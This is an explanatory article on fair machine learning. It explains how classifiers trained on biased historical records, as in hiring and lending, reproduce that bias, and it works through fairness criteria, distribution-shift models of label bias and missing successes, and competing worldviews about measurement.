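# Learning fair models from training data that carry historical bias

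## Why do models trained on past decisions repeat their bias?

Banks, employers and courts use machine learning, which is software that works out rules from examples, to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. The examples usually come from records of past cases. If the people who decided those cases, or who recorded how they turned out, were prejudiced against a group, the records will reflect that prejudice, and a model that fits the records well will repeat it. Fair machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies how to measure and reduce this effect. It focuses on protected groups, which are groups defined by an attribute, such as race or sex, that should not be a basis for unfair treatment.

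In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed, and a model uses the results to recommend for or against each applicant. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The models recommended about 58% of applications. With an average of about 2,400 applications per position, a hiring manager is unlikely to look at those the model did not recommend.

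Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of White applicants'. The usual American test is the "four-fifths rule", which flags a selection procedure when one group's rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. Here the ratio is 90%, which passes. Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately, counting a position as a failure only if the gap was also statistically significant. Among positions with enough applicants who had stated their race, 10.6% failed this test for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Those positions drew 25.9% of all Black applicants' applications and 14.7% of all Asian applicants'. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have gone forward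 if the models had recommended them at the same rate as the most-favoured group. Pooling the positions hides these gaps because a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs can cancel out one that disfavours the same group for finance jobs.

The four-fifths rule deserves less weight than it often gets. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) call it a crude test and point out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. The rule comes from US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidelines, and in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. The ratio of selection rates is still useful for describing who gets through a screen.

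The cause of the gaps is harder to establish. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in that role played its games from how random people in its database played them. The model therefore favours applicants who play like current staff. Bana, one of the researchers interviewed in Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, said those workforces probably aren't very diverse to begin with. She guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race, but made clear that the paper has no causal evidence. The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell how much of the gap a perfectly accurate model would have shown. Pymetrics does, however, try to remove bias from each model it builds. The general way that biased records produce biased models is easier to explain, because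 it follows from what such a model is for.

### What a classifier learns

The pymetrics models are classifiers. A classifier is a rule that takes the known facts about a case, called its features, and returns one of a few possible answers. The correct answer is the case's label. For a job applicant, the features might be grades and an interview score, and the label might be 1 if the person would do the job well and 0 if not. If $X$ is the features, $Y$ is the label and $\hat{Y} = f(X)$ is the classifier's answer, then the classifier's error is $P(\hat{Y} \neq Y)$, the probability that its answer differs from the label.

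The rule with the lowest possible error has a simple form, which the textbook chapter *Classification* states as follows:

$$f(x) = 1 \text{ if } P(Y = 1 \mid X = x) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A classifier must give the same answer to everyone with identical features, so it makes the fewest errors when it gives them the label that most of them have. The rule that does this is called the Bayes optimal classifier. Engineers usually cannot write it down because they don't know the probabilities. Instead, they train a model by searching for a rule that makes few errors on a finite set of labelled examples without merely memorising them.

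The label in the examples, however, is whatever somebody recorded. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a company that wants to predict who will be a good employee, uses performance review scores as the label, and so inherits any bias its managers have. Suppose 100 applicants from one group look the same on paper and 60 of them would do the job well, but managers who mark the group down record only 45 as good. A classifier that minimises error on these records rejects all 100, because the recorded success rate of 45% is below one half. It accepts all the applicants from another group with the same features and the same 60% rate of success if the managers record their successes correctly.

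Rejecting the 100 matches the managers' records 55 times, while accepting them matches only 45 times. But accepting them is actually right 60 times, and rejecting them is right only 40 times. An engineer who compares the two rules on fresh records from the same managers will therefore choose the biased one, and collecting more such records will only make the engineer more confident in that choice. The model does exactly what its training rewards, so in that sense it has no defect.

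Ordinary training is rather good at imitating the records it learns from. *Classification* reports an experiment with US census data from California, Texas and Florida, in which a standard model (a random forest, which averages many decision trees) predicted people's income. Without special adjustment, its scores closely matched the recorded frequencies within each of the three largest racial groups, and among men and among women. Statisticians call this property calibration and usually want it. But a model that matches the records group by group also reproduces any disparities in them. A learning procedure has no general way to distinguish a pattern worth keeping (smokers get cancer more often) from a stereotype, because the difference depends on social and moral judgement and doesn't appear in the data.

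Repeating past bias does not necessarily make a model worse than the people it replaces. *Introduction* cites a 2002 study of mortgage lending by Gates, Perry and Zorn, in which automated underwriting was more accurate than human judgement and produced smaller racial disparities. How much bias a model repeats depends on what its labels record and who recorded them.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

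In the example of the 100 applicants, the classifier had to tell the two groups apart, so an obvious remedy is to delete the column that records race or sex. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the course notes for Stanford's MS&E 125, calls this the folk theory of fair machine learning. It describes checking the list of features for such columns as the easiest test to do, but also the hardest to defend.

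A model trained without group membership can still repeat past bias if another feature, such as postcode, is correlated with it. Suppose a town has two postcodes with 1,000 applicants in each. In the north, 900 applicants belong to one group and 100 to another; in the south the numbers are reversed. Past managers accepted 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, regardless of postcode. The records therefore contain 560 acceptances from the north (540 plus 20) and 240 from the south (60 plus 180). An engineer deletes the group column and trains a classifier on postcode alone. Since the acceptance rate is 56% in the north and 24% in the south, the rule with the fewest errors accepts everyone in the north and no one in the south. This rule accepts 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The gap between the groups grows from 40 percentage points to 80 because the classifier gives every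 applicant in a postcode the decision that most applicants there received.

A 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that, in many US cities, the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share of White residents. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas based on efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. *Introduction*, which retells the case, cautions that outsiders do not know how far machine learning was involved.

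Deleting the postcode as well does not help much more. A visit to one particular website may be only weakly correlated with being female, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such features, and together they identify the group well. If a model trained on the full data relied on the protected attribute, a model trained without it can usually reconstruct the attribute from the remaining features. These features, called proxies, are often relevant to the job too, so removing all of them may leave little to predict with. For example, the age at which someone began programming is correlated with gender in societies where boys start earlier, but it also helps predict how well the person programs.

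The pymetrics models, for example, used only data from gameplay. They never received an applicant's name, race, gender or age, and still recommended racial groups at different rates. Deleting an attribute such as race also makes gaps between groups impossible to measure, because nobody knows who belongs to which group. Only 40% of the pymetrics applicants had stated their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions.

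### A worked example and three definitions of fairness

An unbiased classifier is easier to describe for a population whose true outcomes are known, so we use an invented one with 3,000 job applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of each group has a strong record and half a weak one. In both groups, 80% of applicants with strong records would succeed in the job, and 20% of those with weak records would. Later sections will distort the data on these applicants in various ways and try to correct the distortions.

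| Group | Record | Applicants | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| A | Weak | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 |
| B | Strong | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| B | Weak | 500 | 100 | 400 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive, here the share who would succeed. It is 0.5 in both groups (1,500 of 3,000 in group A and 500 of 1,000 in group B). The Bayes optimal classifier accepts only people with strong records, because their chance of success is 0.8, which is above one half, while everyone else's is 0.2.

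- The selection rate is the share of the group that the rule accepts. It is 1,500/3,000 in group A and 500/1,000 in group B, or 0.5 in both.
- The true positive rate is the share accepted among those who would succeed: 1,200/1,500 in group A and 400/500 in group B, or 0.8.
- The false positive rate is the share accepted among those who would fail: 300/1,500 and 100/500, or 0.2.

Each common fairness criterion requires some of these numbers to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$, where $G$ is the group. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$, so that people who would succeed have the same chance of acceptance in either group. Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. (*Classification* calls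 demographic parity "independence" and equalized odds "separation".) The rule "accept strong records" meets all three criteria.

The rule meets the criteria only because the base rates are equal. Suppose just 200 of the 1,000 applicants in group B had strong records, and that applicants with strong records still had an 80% chance of success and those with weak records 20%. Then 160 of the strong and 160 of the weak would succeed, and group B's base rate would be 0.32. Accepting only applicants with strong records would still produce the fewest errors. But group B's selection rate would be 0.2, its true positive rate 160/320 = 0.5, and its false positive rate 40/680, or about 0.06. The rule would fail every criterion, although it treats applicants with the same record alike.

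Could some other rule satisfy them all? A line of algebra rules it out for any useful classifier. In a group with base rate $p$, true positive rate $T$ and false positive rate $F$,

$$\text{selection rate} = T\,p + F\,(1-p).$$

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate $T$ and false positive rate $F$, so their selection rates differ by $(T-F)(p_A - p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' base rates. Demographic parity requires that difference to be zero. If the base rates differ, $T$ must equal $F$, which means the classifier accepts people who would fail at the same rate as people who would succeed. Equal opportunity doesn't constrain the false positive rates, so it can hold together with demographic parity, but only if the classifier accepts more of those who would fail in the group with the lower base rate.

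We therefore have to choose among the criteria, and each has a known weakness. A company can satisfy demographic parity by hiring at the same rate from two groups but choosing carefully in only one. The people hired carelessly will then do worse, leaving their group with a poor track record. Equalized odds avoids this by taking the label into account, but critics object that when base rates differ, it forces the classifier to perform worse for some groups than it could. *Classification* defends the criterion on the grounds that unequal error rates show which group the mistakes harm most, and this is often a group already at a disadvantage.

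Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on accurate labels. The worked example assumes the true outcomes are known, but an employer has only its records. If managers have underrated people in group B, a classifier can have equal true positive rates when measured against those records and still reject many people in group B who would have succeeded. Demographic parity does not use the label, so it avoids this problem, but it also does not account for any real difference between the groups.

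An engineer can try to reduce the bias by correcting the data before training, building a fairness criterion into the training, or adjusting the decisions of a finished model, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. Intervening in training can give the most accurate result for a given criterion but requires access to the raw data and the training process. Adjusting decisions works on any finished model, even one bought from a vendor, but people often object that it openly uses group membership.

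## How can historical bias be written as a gap between two data distributions?

Whether a correction works depends on what went wrong with the data. If a bank has few files on people from one group, collecting more may help, but more files from the same staff will not help if the staff misjudged those people. Researchers make this difference precise by comparing two probability distributions. The observed distribution produced the training data. The desired distribution is free of the bias in question, and the engineer wants the model to perform well on it.

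A distribution here gives the probability of every combination of group, features and label. In the worked example of 4,000 applicants, the probability of picking someone from group B who has a strong record and would succeed is 400/4,000, or 0.1. Machine learning normally assumes that training examples and future cases come from the same distribution, and models often fail when the distributions differ, even if nobody was prejudiced. The textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness* describes early speech recognition in cars, which failed to recognise many speakers who were not men because most of the training recordings were of men. Even the Bayes optimal classifier for men's speech would generally not be optimal for other people's speech.

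### Which part of the distribution each bias changes

We can split the joint distribution of group $g$, features $x$ and label $y$ into three factors:

$$P(g, x, y) = P(g)\,P(x \mid g)\,P(y \mid x, g).$$

$P(g)$ is each group's share of the data, $P(x \mid g)$ is the mix of features within a group, and $P(y \mid x, g)$ is the chance of each label for people in that group with those features. A Bayes optimal classifier that takes the group as an input depends only on $P(y \mid x, g)$, because it accepts people whose chance of a positive label is above one half. A bias that does not change $P(y \mid x, g)$ therefore does not change the optimal classifier, although it can make that classifier harder to learn.

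| Bias | What happens | Factors that change |
|---|---|---|
| Under-representation of a whole group | People in group B enter the data less often, whatever their features or outcomes | $P(g)$ |
| Missing successes | People in group B who would succeed enter the data less often than those who would fail | All three |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only for people who received a certain past decision | $P(g)$ and $P(x \mid g)$, and sometimes $P(y \mid x, g)$ |
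| Label bias | Someone records successes in group B as failures | $P(y \mid x, g)$ |
| Distorted features | A recorded feature understates the qualities of people in group B | $P(x \mid g)$ and $P(y \mid x, g)$ |

Under-representing a whole group changes its share of the training data but not the mix of features or the chances of success within the group. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) calls this subpopulation shift. The total error is a weighted average, $(1-\pi)R_A + \pi R_B$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the error rates in the two groups and $\pi$ is group B's share. If group B makes up 25% of the population but only 5% of the training data, training gives its errors a fifth of the weight they should have. Under-representation does harm when one rule must serve both groups but cannot suit both, or when 5% of the data is too little to learn from.

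Selective labels are harder to classify. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Suppose 100 people in group B have identical files and 60 of them would repay. If the bank lends to 20 of them at random, about 12 will repay, so the recorded rate will be about right even though the data contain too few people like these. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes while the chance of each label given the features stays the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies a similar case, where the chance of observing someone's outcome depends on their features.

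Now suppose a loan officer interviews all 100 and lends only to the 20 who impress him most, of whom 18 repay. The files do not mention the interviews, so a model trained on these loans would estimate a 90% chance of repayment for everyone with that file. This error favours group B, even if the officer was stricter with its members than with others. Selective labels can therefore distort a model in either direction, depending on what the decision-maker knew. And if the bank never lent to people with a certain file, the data contain no information about their chances of repaying.

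Label bias, as in the records of the managers who marked one group down, changes only $P(y \mid x, g)$. Features can mislead even when every label is right. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) describes a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. In the worked example, suppose the files wrongly list half of group B's 500 strong applicants as weak. Of the 750 people in group B now listed as weak, 300 would succeed (200 who are truly strong and 100 who are truly weak), or 40%, so a classifier rejects them all. If new applicants' files have the same defect, the classifier turns away 200 strong applicants who would have succeeded. The paper therefore separates the cases where the true features are available when the model makes a decision from those where they are not.

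### Testing a model on the desired distribution

In *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023) connected fairness to research on dataset shift, where training data differ systematically from test data. They treat under-representation of a group as a covariate shift, counting the group as one of the inputs. Discriminatory labels are a concept shift, meaning that $P(y \mid x, g)$ differs between training and test. Covariate shifts usually come from the way people were sampled, and concept shifts from biased decisions in the past.

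A model tested on new records from the same source scores better if it copies their bias, so Grabowicz and colleagues propose training on data that may contain discrimination but measuring the error on data that contain none. They call this error the cross-loss.

Their example concerns interest rates on loans. Fair clerks charge $b - x$, where $b$ is a base rate and $x$ is the applicant's relative salary. Discriminating clerks charge $b - x + z$, where $z$ is positive for non-White applicants and negative for White ones. A model trained on the discriminating clerks' decisions, with race among its inputs, learns their rule exactly. It makes no errors on a test set of their other decisions, but its cross-loss is the average of $z^2$.

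The same example shows how much deleting race reduces the cross-loss. Suppose a postcode score $w$ is correlated with race, and salary is unrelated to either. Without race, the model learns $b - x + rw$, where $r$ measures how closely $w$ tracks $z$, and its cross-loss is $r^2$ times the average of $w^2$. If $z$ and $w$ both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, deleting race reduces the cross-loss from 1 to 0.25 when their correlation is 0.5, but only to 0.81 when it is 0.9.

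Engineers rarely have a set of decisions known to be free of discrimination. Some members of a hiring team may discriminate while others do not, but the engineer usually cannot tell which decisions were discriminatory. For their synthetic tests, Grabowicz and colleagues generated fair decisions and then added discrimination themselves. Such tests measure how well a method handles the kind of discrimination that was added, but a real dataset may contain another kind.

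### How data collection produces the gap

The three factors describe how the observed distribution differs from the desired one, but not how the difference arose. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) look for the cause in each stage of building and using a model. They begin with an imaginary medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker has a model for hiring lab technicians that rates women as less suitable than men. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes. The medical data had too few women, so more records helped. The hiring model was trained on human ratings as labels, and the added examples had the same kind of ratings.

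Suresh and Guttag describe data collection with three functions. A sampling function $s$ picks people from the population, $r$ turns their real characteristics into recorded features, and $t$ turns their real outcomes into recorded labels. Collecting more data changes only $s$, so it cannot fix a fault in $r$ or $t$, such as the co-worker's problem, which was in $t$.

Of the seven sources of harm in their framework, three concern the training data:

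- Representation bias comes from $s$, or from choosing the wrong population to sample. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it do worse at recognising some things, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan or India.
- Measurement bias comes from $r$ or $t$. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, relies on arrests as a measure of crime. Police watch minority communities more closely, so the same behaviour leads to more arrests there.
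- Historical bias remains even when $s$, $r$ and $t$ are all accurate, because the world they describe is unjust.

The other four enter later, so correcting the training distribution does not necessarily remove them. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups in which the same feature means different things. For example, general language tools misread the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago, who used some emojis and hashtags in their own way. Learning bias comes from the training method. For example, shrinking a model to save memory tends to reduce accuracy most on rare kinds of examples. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative test data. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so good average scores hid how poorly commercial systems performed on this group. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something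 it was not built for, such as setting the length of a prison sentence from a prediction of reoffending.

### A bias model with three parameters

To calculate what missing successes and label bias do to a classifier, we need to know how often each occurs. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proposed a model with three parameters. It leaves group A's data as they are in the desired distribution and alters group B's in two steps:

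1. Each person in group B who would succeed stays in the data with probability $\beta_{pos}$, and each person who would fail stays with probability $\beta_{neg}$. The others disappear.
2. Each remaining success is relabelled as a failure with probability $\nu$.

People who would succeed might be missing from the data because they had better options elsewhere, and a biased manager who scores CVs could have relabelled some of those who remain. Relabelling happens after people go missing, so $\beta_{pos}$ applies to everyone who would truly succeed, whatever label they later receive. The probabilities do not depend on a person's features, which is a strong assumption.

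Blum and Stangl also assume that, in the desired distribution, the Bayes optimal classifier accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) points out that this assumption makes their distribution ideal by construction, since its most accurate classifier is fair. The worked example also meets the assumption, with an error rate of 20% in each group.

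Now suppose managers record half of group B's successes as failures ($\nu = 0.5$) and nobody goes missing ($\beta_{pos} = \beta_{neg} = 1$). The data on group B become:

| Record | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | Recorded success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Weak | 50 | 450 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Suppose instead that every label is correct, but only a fifth of group B's successes reach the data ($\beta_{pos} = 0.2$, $\beta_{neg} = 1$, $\nu = 0$):

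| Record | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | Recorded success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Weak | 20 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The missing successes change all three factors. Group B's share of the data drops from 25% to 17% (600 of 3,600), the share of its members with strong records drops from 50% to 30%, and the success rates fall, as the table shows.

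In both tables, group B's success rates are all below one half, so the rule with the fewest errors on the records rejects everyone in group B. It still accepts group A's strong applicants. Of the 500 strong applicants it rejects in group B, 400 would have succeeded. The rule makes 1,100 mistakes on 4,000 applicants, a true error of 27.5%, compared with 20% for the Bayes optimal classifier.

The engineer cannot see this from the records. With missing successes, the rule appears to make 600 mistakes in group A and 100 in group B, out of 3,600 people. This error of 19.4% looks slightly better than the best any rule can do on the real population. With label bias, the apparent error is 21.25%, which is 6.25 percentage points too low, although only 250 of the 4,000 labels are wrong. *Bias and Fairness* shows that the error on the new distribution exceeds the error on the old one by at most twice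 the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. With label bias, that distance is 250/4,000, or 0.0625, so the limit is 12.5 percentage points.

The harm appears abruptly when the bias crosses a threshold. Under label bias, the recorded success rate of group B's strong applicants is $0.8(1-\nu)$, which falls below one half once $\nu$ exceeds 0.375. At $\nu = 0.35$ the classifier would still make the same decisions as the Bayes optimal one, but at $\nu = 0.4$ it would reject all of group B. With missing successes alone, it would do so once $\beta_{pos}$ falls below 0.25. Biases that are harmless separately can also do harm together. Among strong applicants, losing half the successes leaves a recorded success rate of 0.67, and relabelling 30% of successes as failures leaves 0.56, but doing both leaves 0.47, which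 is below one half.

Blum and Stangl point out that missing successes mislead the classifier only when the features do not fully determine the outcome. If every strong applicant in group B would succeed, all the strong applicants from that group in the data would be successes, however few there were, and a classifier with enough data would still accept them. Label bias can mislead the classifier even then, because some strong applicants are relabelled as failures.

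### Why the order of applicants matters

Both tables follow from a formula that Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived from Blum and Stangl's model. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that someone in group B with features $x$ would succeed, and take $N$ such people. Of these, $N\eta$ would succeed and $N(1-\eta)$ would fail. After some of them go missing, $N\beta_{pos}\eta$ successes and $N\beta_{neg}(1-\eta)$ failures remain. Relabelling leaves a fraction $1-\nu$ of the successes marked as such and does not change the total. The recorded success rate is therefore

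$$\tilde{\eta}(x) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\beta_{pos}\,\eta(x)}{\beta_{pos}\,\eta(x) + \beta_{neg}\,(1-\eta(x))}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $\beta_{pos}$ and writing $c = \beta_{neg}/\beta_{pos}$ gives

$$\tilde{\eta}(x) = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\eta(x)}{(1-c)\,\eta(x) + c}.$$

For the table with label bias, $c = 1$ and $\nu = 0.5$, so the formula reduces to $0.5\,\eta$ and gives 0.4 for strong records and 0.1 for weak ones. For the table with missing successes, $c = 5$ and $\nu = 0$, so strong records get $0.8/(-3.2+5) = 0.8/1.8 = 0.44$ and weak ones get $0.2/(-0.8+5) = 0.2/4.2 = 0.05$. These values match the counts.

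The two survival probabilities affect $\tilde{\eta}$ only through their ratio. If successes and failures go missing at the same rate, then $c = 1$, and without relabelling $\tilde{\eta}$ equals $\eta$. This is why under-representation of a whole group leaves the best rule unchanged.

The recorded rate also rises whenever the true rate does. The slope of $\tilde{\eta}$ with respect to $\eta$ is $(1-\nu)c/((1-c)\eta+c)^2$, which is positive as long as some successes keep their label and some members of each kind survive. So if one member of group B has a better chance of success than another, the biased data still put them in the right order. Only the cut-off of one half is wrong. Setting $\eta = 1/2$ in the formula gives the cut-off that would reproduce the Bayes optimal decisions:

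$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{1-\nu}{1+c}.$$

With label bias, this cutoff is 0.25, which lies between group B's recorded rates of 0.40 and 0.10. With missing successes, it is 1/6, which lies between 0.44 and 0.05. An engineer who knew $\nu$ and $c$ could therefore undo the bias without correcting any labels. One who didn't know them would need to find only one number, group B's cutoff, because the ranking is already right. This is why a fairness constraint can recover the unbiased classifier under some conditions.

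Sharma and Deshpande show that some other biases preserve the order too. If managers mark a fraction $\epsilon_1$ of a group's successes as failures and a fraction $\epsilon_0$ of its failures as successes, the recorded rate is $(1-\epsilon_1-\epsilon_0)\,\eta + \epsilon_0$, which rises with $\eta$ as long as the two fractions sum to less than 1. They also consider a shift in a group's base rate that leaves the typical features of its successes and of its failures unchanged, which has the same effect as missing successes.

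The order holds only within a group. If managers relabelled 80% of group B's successes as failures, its strong applicants would have a recorded rate of 0.16, below the 0.20 of group A's weak applicants. The result also depends on the bias being the same for everyone in group B. If managers relabelled 90% of the successes among the group's strong applicants but none among its weak ones, the recorded rates would be 0.08 for the strong and 0.20 for the weak. Any cut-off on these rates that accepts the strong applicants would also accept the weak ones. Real managers may well be biased unevenly like this, so the assumption needs checking in each case.

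### How much each bias matters on real data

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared under-representation and label bias on five standard tabular datasets about people and two medical image datasets. They either removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or relabelled some of that group's positive examples as negative, then tested the models on unaltered data. They measured fairness by the gap between the groups' true positive rates, which equal opportunity requires to be zero.

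Removing the disadvantaged group made the gap significantly wider in only two of eight comparisons. In Adult, a dataset on personal income, removing all the women widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. Relabelling just 20% of the high-earning women as low earners had the same effect, and relabelling all of them widened the gap to 0.55. In a set of chest X-rays, removing all the women widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, while relabelling all their positive cases as negative widened it to 0.48.

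Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the literature overemphasises under-representation. Their results support this only for under-representation in which successes and failures disappear at the same rate. They did not test missing successes, which can be as harmful as label bias in the worked example. They also report that, with 20% of the positive labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons. Most of those differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so this is weak evidence for leaving the group out.

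Label bias did much less damage in some datasets than in others, and the worked example suggests why. So far the classifier has had access to each applicant's group. Without that information, it would have to pool the groups. After the label bias above, 1,400 of the 2,000 strong records would be labeled successes (1,200 from group A and 200 from group B). The classifier would then correctly accept all strong applicants, because group A's correct labels would outnumber group B's wrong ones. This works because a strong record means the same thing in both groups and no other feature reveals the group. Blum and Stangl avoid this easy case by allowing the best rule to differ between groups.

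Ceccon and colleagues measured how well a classifier could predict the protected attribute from the other features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the two datasets with the lowest scores, both below 0.7, even relabelling every positive example in the disadvantaged group did not widen the gap significantly. The score was 0.93 for sex in the Adult data and above 0.99 in the X-ray data.

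Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report a similar pattern in medical images. They relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative and found no significant loss of accuracy where the same kind of score was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group as the score rose. In both studies, label bias did the most harm where the model could infer each person's group.

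Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased only because they are random samples of the original datasets. One of those datasets is the COMPAS data on reoffending. Suresh and Guttag explain that data of this kind use arrests as a proxy for crimes. The experiments measure the harm from the bias the researchers added, and they treat the original labels as correct even if those labels were already biased.

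## Which distribution should the model learn instead?

When managers record half of group B's successes as failures, the desired distribution is the true one, in which those applicants count as successes. This choice needs no debate, though an engineer may be unable to recover the true distribution.

Records can also be accurate about people whom the world has treated unjustly. In 2020 the pandemic stopped England's A-level exams, which decide university places, so the exams regulator Ofqual assigned grades with an algorithm that fitted each school's grades to its past results. Strong pupils at schools with weak results therefore got lower marks than they deserved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, point out that this harmed poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities most. After a public outcry, officials raised marks in line with teachers'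 predictions, which dealt with the errors about individual pupils. But the schools' past results, which may have been accurate, reflected unequal schooling, tutoring and parental support, and raising marks did nothing about that inequality.

The worked example has a version of this problem too. Suppose again that worse schools leave only 200 of group B's 1,000 applicants with strong records, so that 320 would succeed. An employer who wants to fill today's jobs might take the present population as the desired distribution, with a base rate of 0.32 in group B. Another employer might think applicants should not lose out because of their schools, and prefer the distribution that equal schooling would have produced, in which half of group B have strong records. More data on the applicants would not settle this, because the employers already agree on the facts and disagree on a value judgement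 about who should bear the consequences of the bad schools.

### Construct space and observed space

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, named three spaces that such arguments tend to mix up. The construct space contains the qualities on which people would like to base a decision, such as an applicant's knowledge of the job. The observed space contains what they can measure, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the possible outcomes. A model's inputs come only from the observed space, so any guarantee about how it treats people's real qualities needs an assumption about the construct space or its link to the observed space.

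Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Each space comes with a distance $d$, which measures how much two people differ for the purpose of the task. "What you see is what you get" means that measurement barely changes these distances. For any two people $p$ and $q$ and some small $\epsilon$,

$$|d_{\text{construct}}(p,q) - d_{\text{observed}}(p,q)| \le \epsilon.$$

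A college that accepts this assumption believes it can combine exam scores and grades in a way that correctly compares applicants' real ability.

"We're all equal" is a claim about the construct space alone. It means that the relevant qualities have almost the same distribution in every group. Formally, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups is below $\epsilon$. This distance is the smallest average amount by which we would have to move the members of one group to make its distribution match the other's. Any larger gap in the observed space must then come from how people were measured. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for African American students, in which case equal scores may not mean equal ability.

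This second assumption has a factual and a moral reading. On the factual reading, the groups are equally able and the records distort this. On the moral reading, the decision should treat the groups as equal even though they may differ by the time it is made, because any difference has causes outside their members' control. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the practical consequences differ. If group B's applicants are as able as group A's, an employer who accepts more of them gains good staff. If bad schools have left some of group B's applicants less prepared, somebody has to pay for training or accept worse work for a while.

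A college must also decide when to measure the construct. It could aim to admit people with high ability at the time they apply, or people with high potential at birth. Friedler and colleagues draw on John Roemer, who studies equality of opportunity and attributes such disagreements to different views about the age at which society should have equalized opportunities. A college could trust its exams completely as a measure of present ability and still assume that all groups have equal potential at birth.

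The two worldviews call for different procedures. If the measurements are accurate, a college can be fair by treating people with similar records similarly. If the measurements exaggerate the gap between groups, that procedure reproduces the exaggeration in its decisions. Equalising the groups' outcomes avoids this when the groups are equal in the construct space. If they are not equal, it treats the better-qualified group worse than its members' qualities warrant. Even with accurate measurements, a yes-or-no decision is not perfectly fair in Friedler and colleagues' sense, because any cut-off will separate some people who are almost identical.

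### Which fairness criterion does each assumption support?

In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) used the worldviews to argue about demographic parity and equalized odds. They write $Y'$ for the construct, such as whether someone will reoffend, and $Y$ for the record, such as whether the police arrest them again. In this notation, "what you see is what you get" means $Y' = Y$, and "we're all equal" means $Y'$ is independent of the group.

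Their argument starts from a kind of discrimination they call disparity amplification. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, a model amplifies disparity if

$$|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B)| > |P(Y'=1 \mid A) - P(Y'=1 \mid B)|.$$

A model amplifies disparity when the gap in its decisions is larger than the real gap between the groups. Yeom and Tschantz hold that a worldview supports a fairness criterion if, whenever the worldview is true, no model that meets the criterion amplifies disparity and a perfect predictor of $Y'$ always meets the criterion.

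Demographic parity makes the left side zero, so a model that satisfies it cannot amplify disparity. "We're all equal" supports demographic parity because, if the groups are equal, a perfect predictor also accepts them at equal rates.

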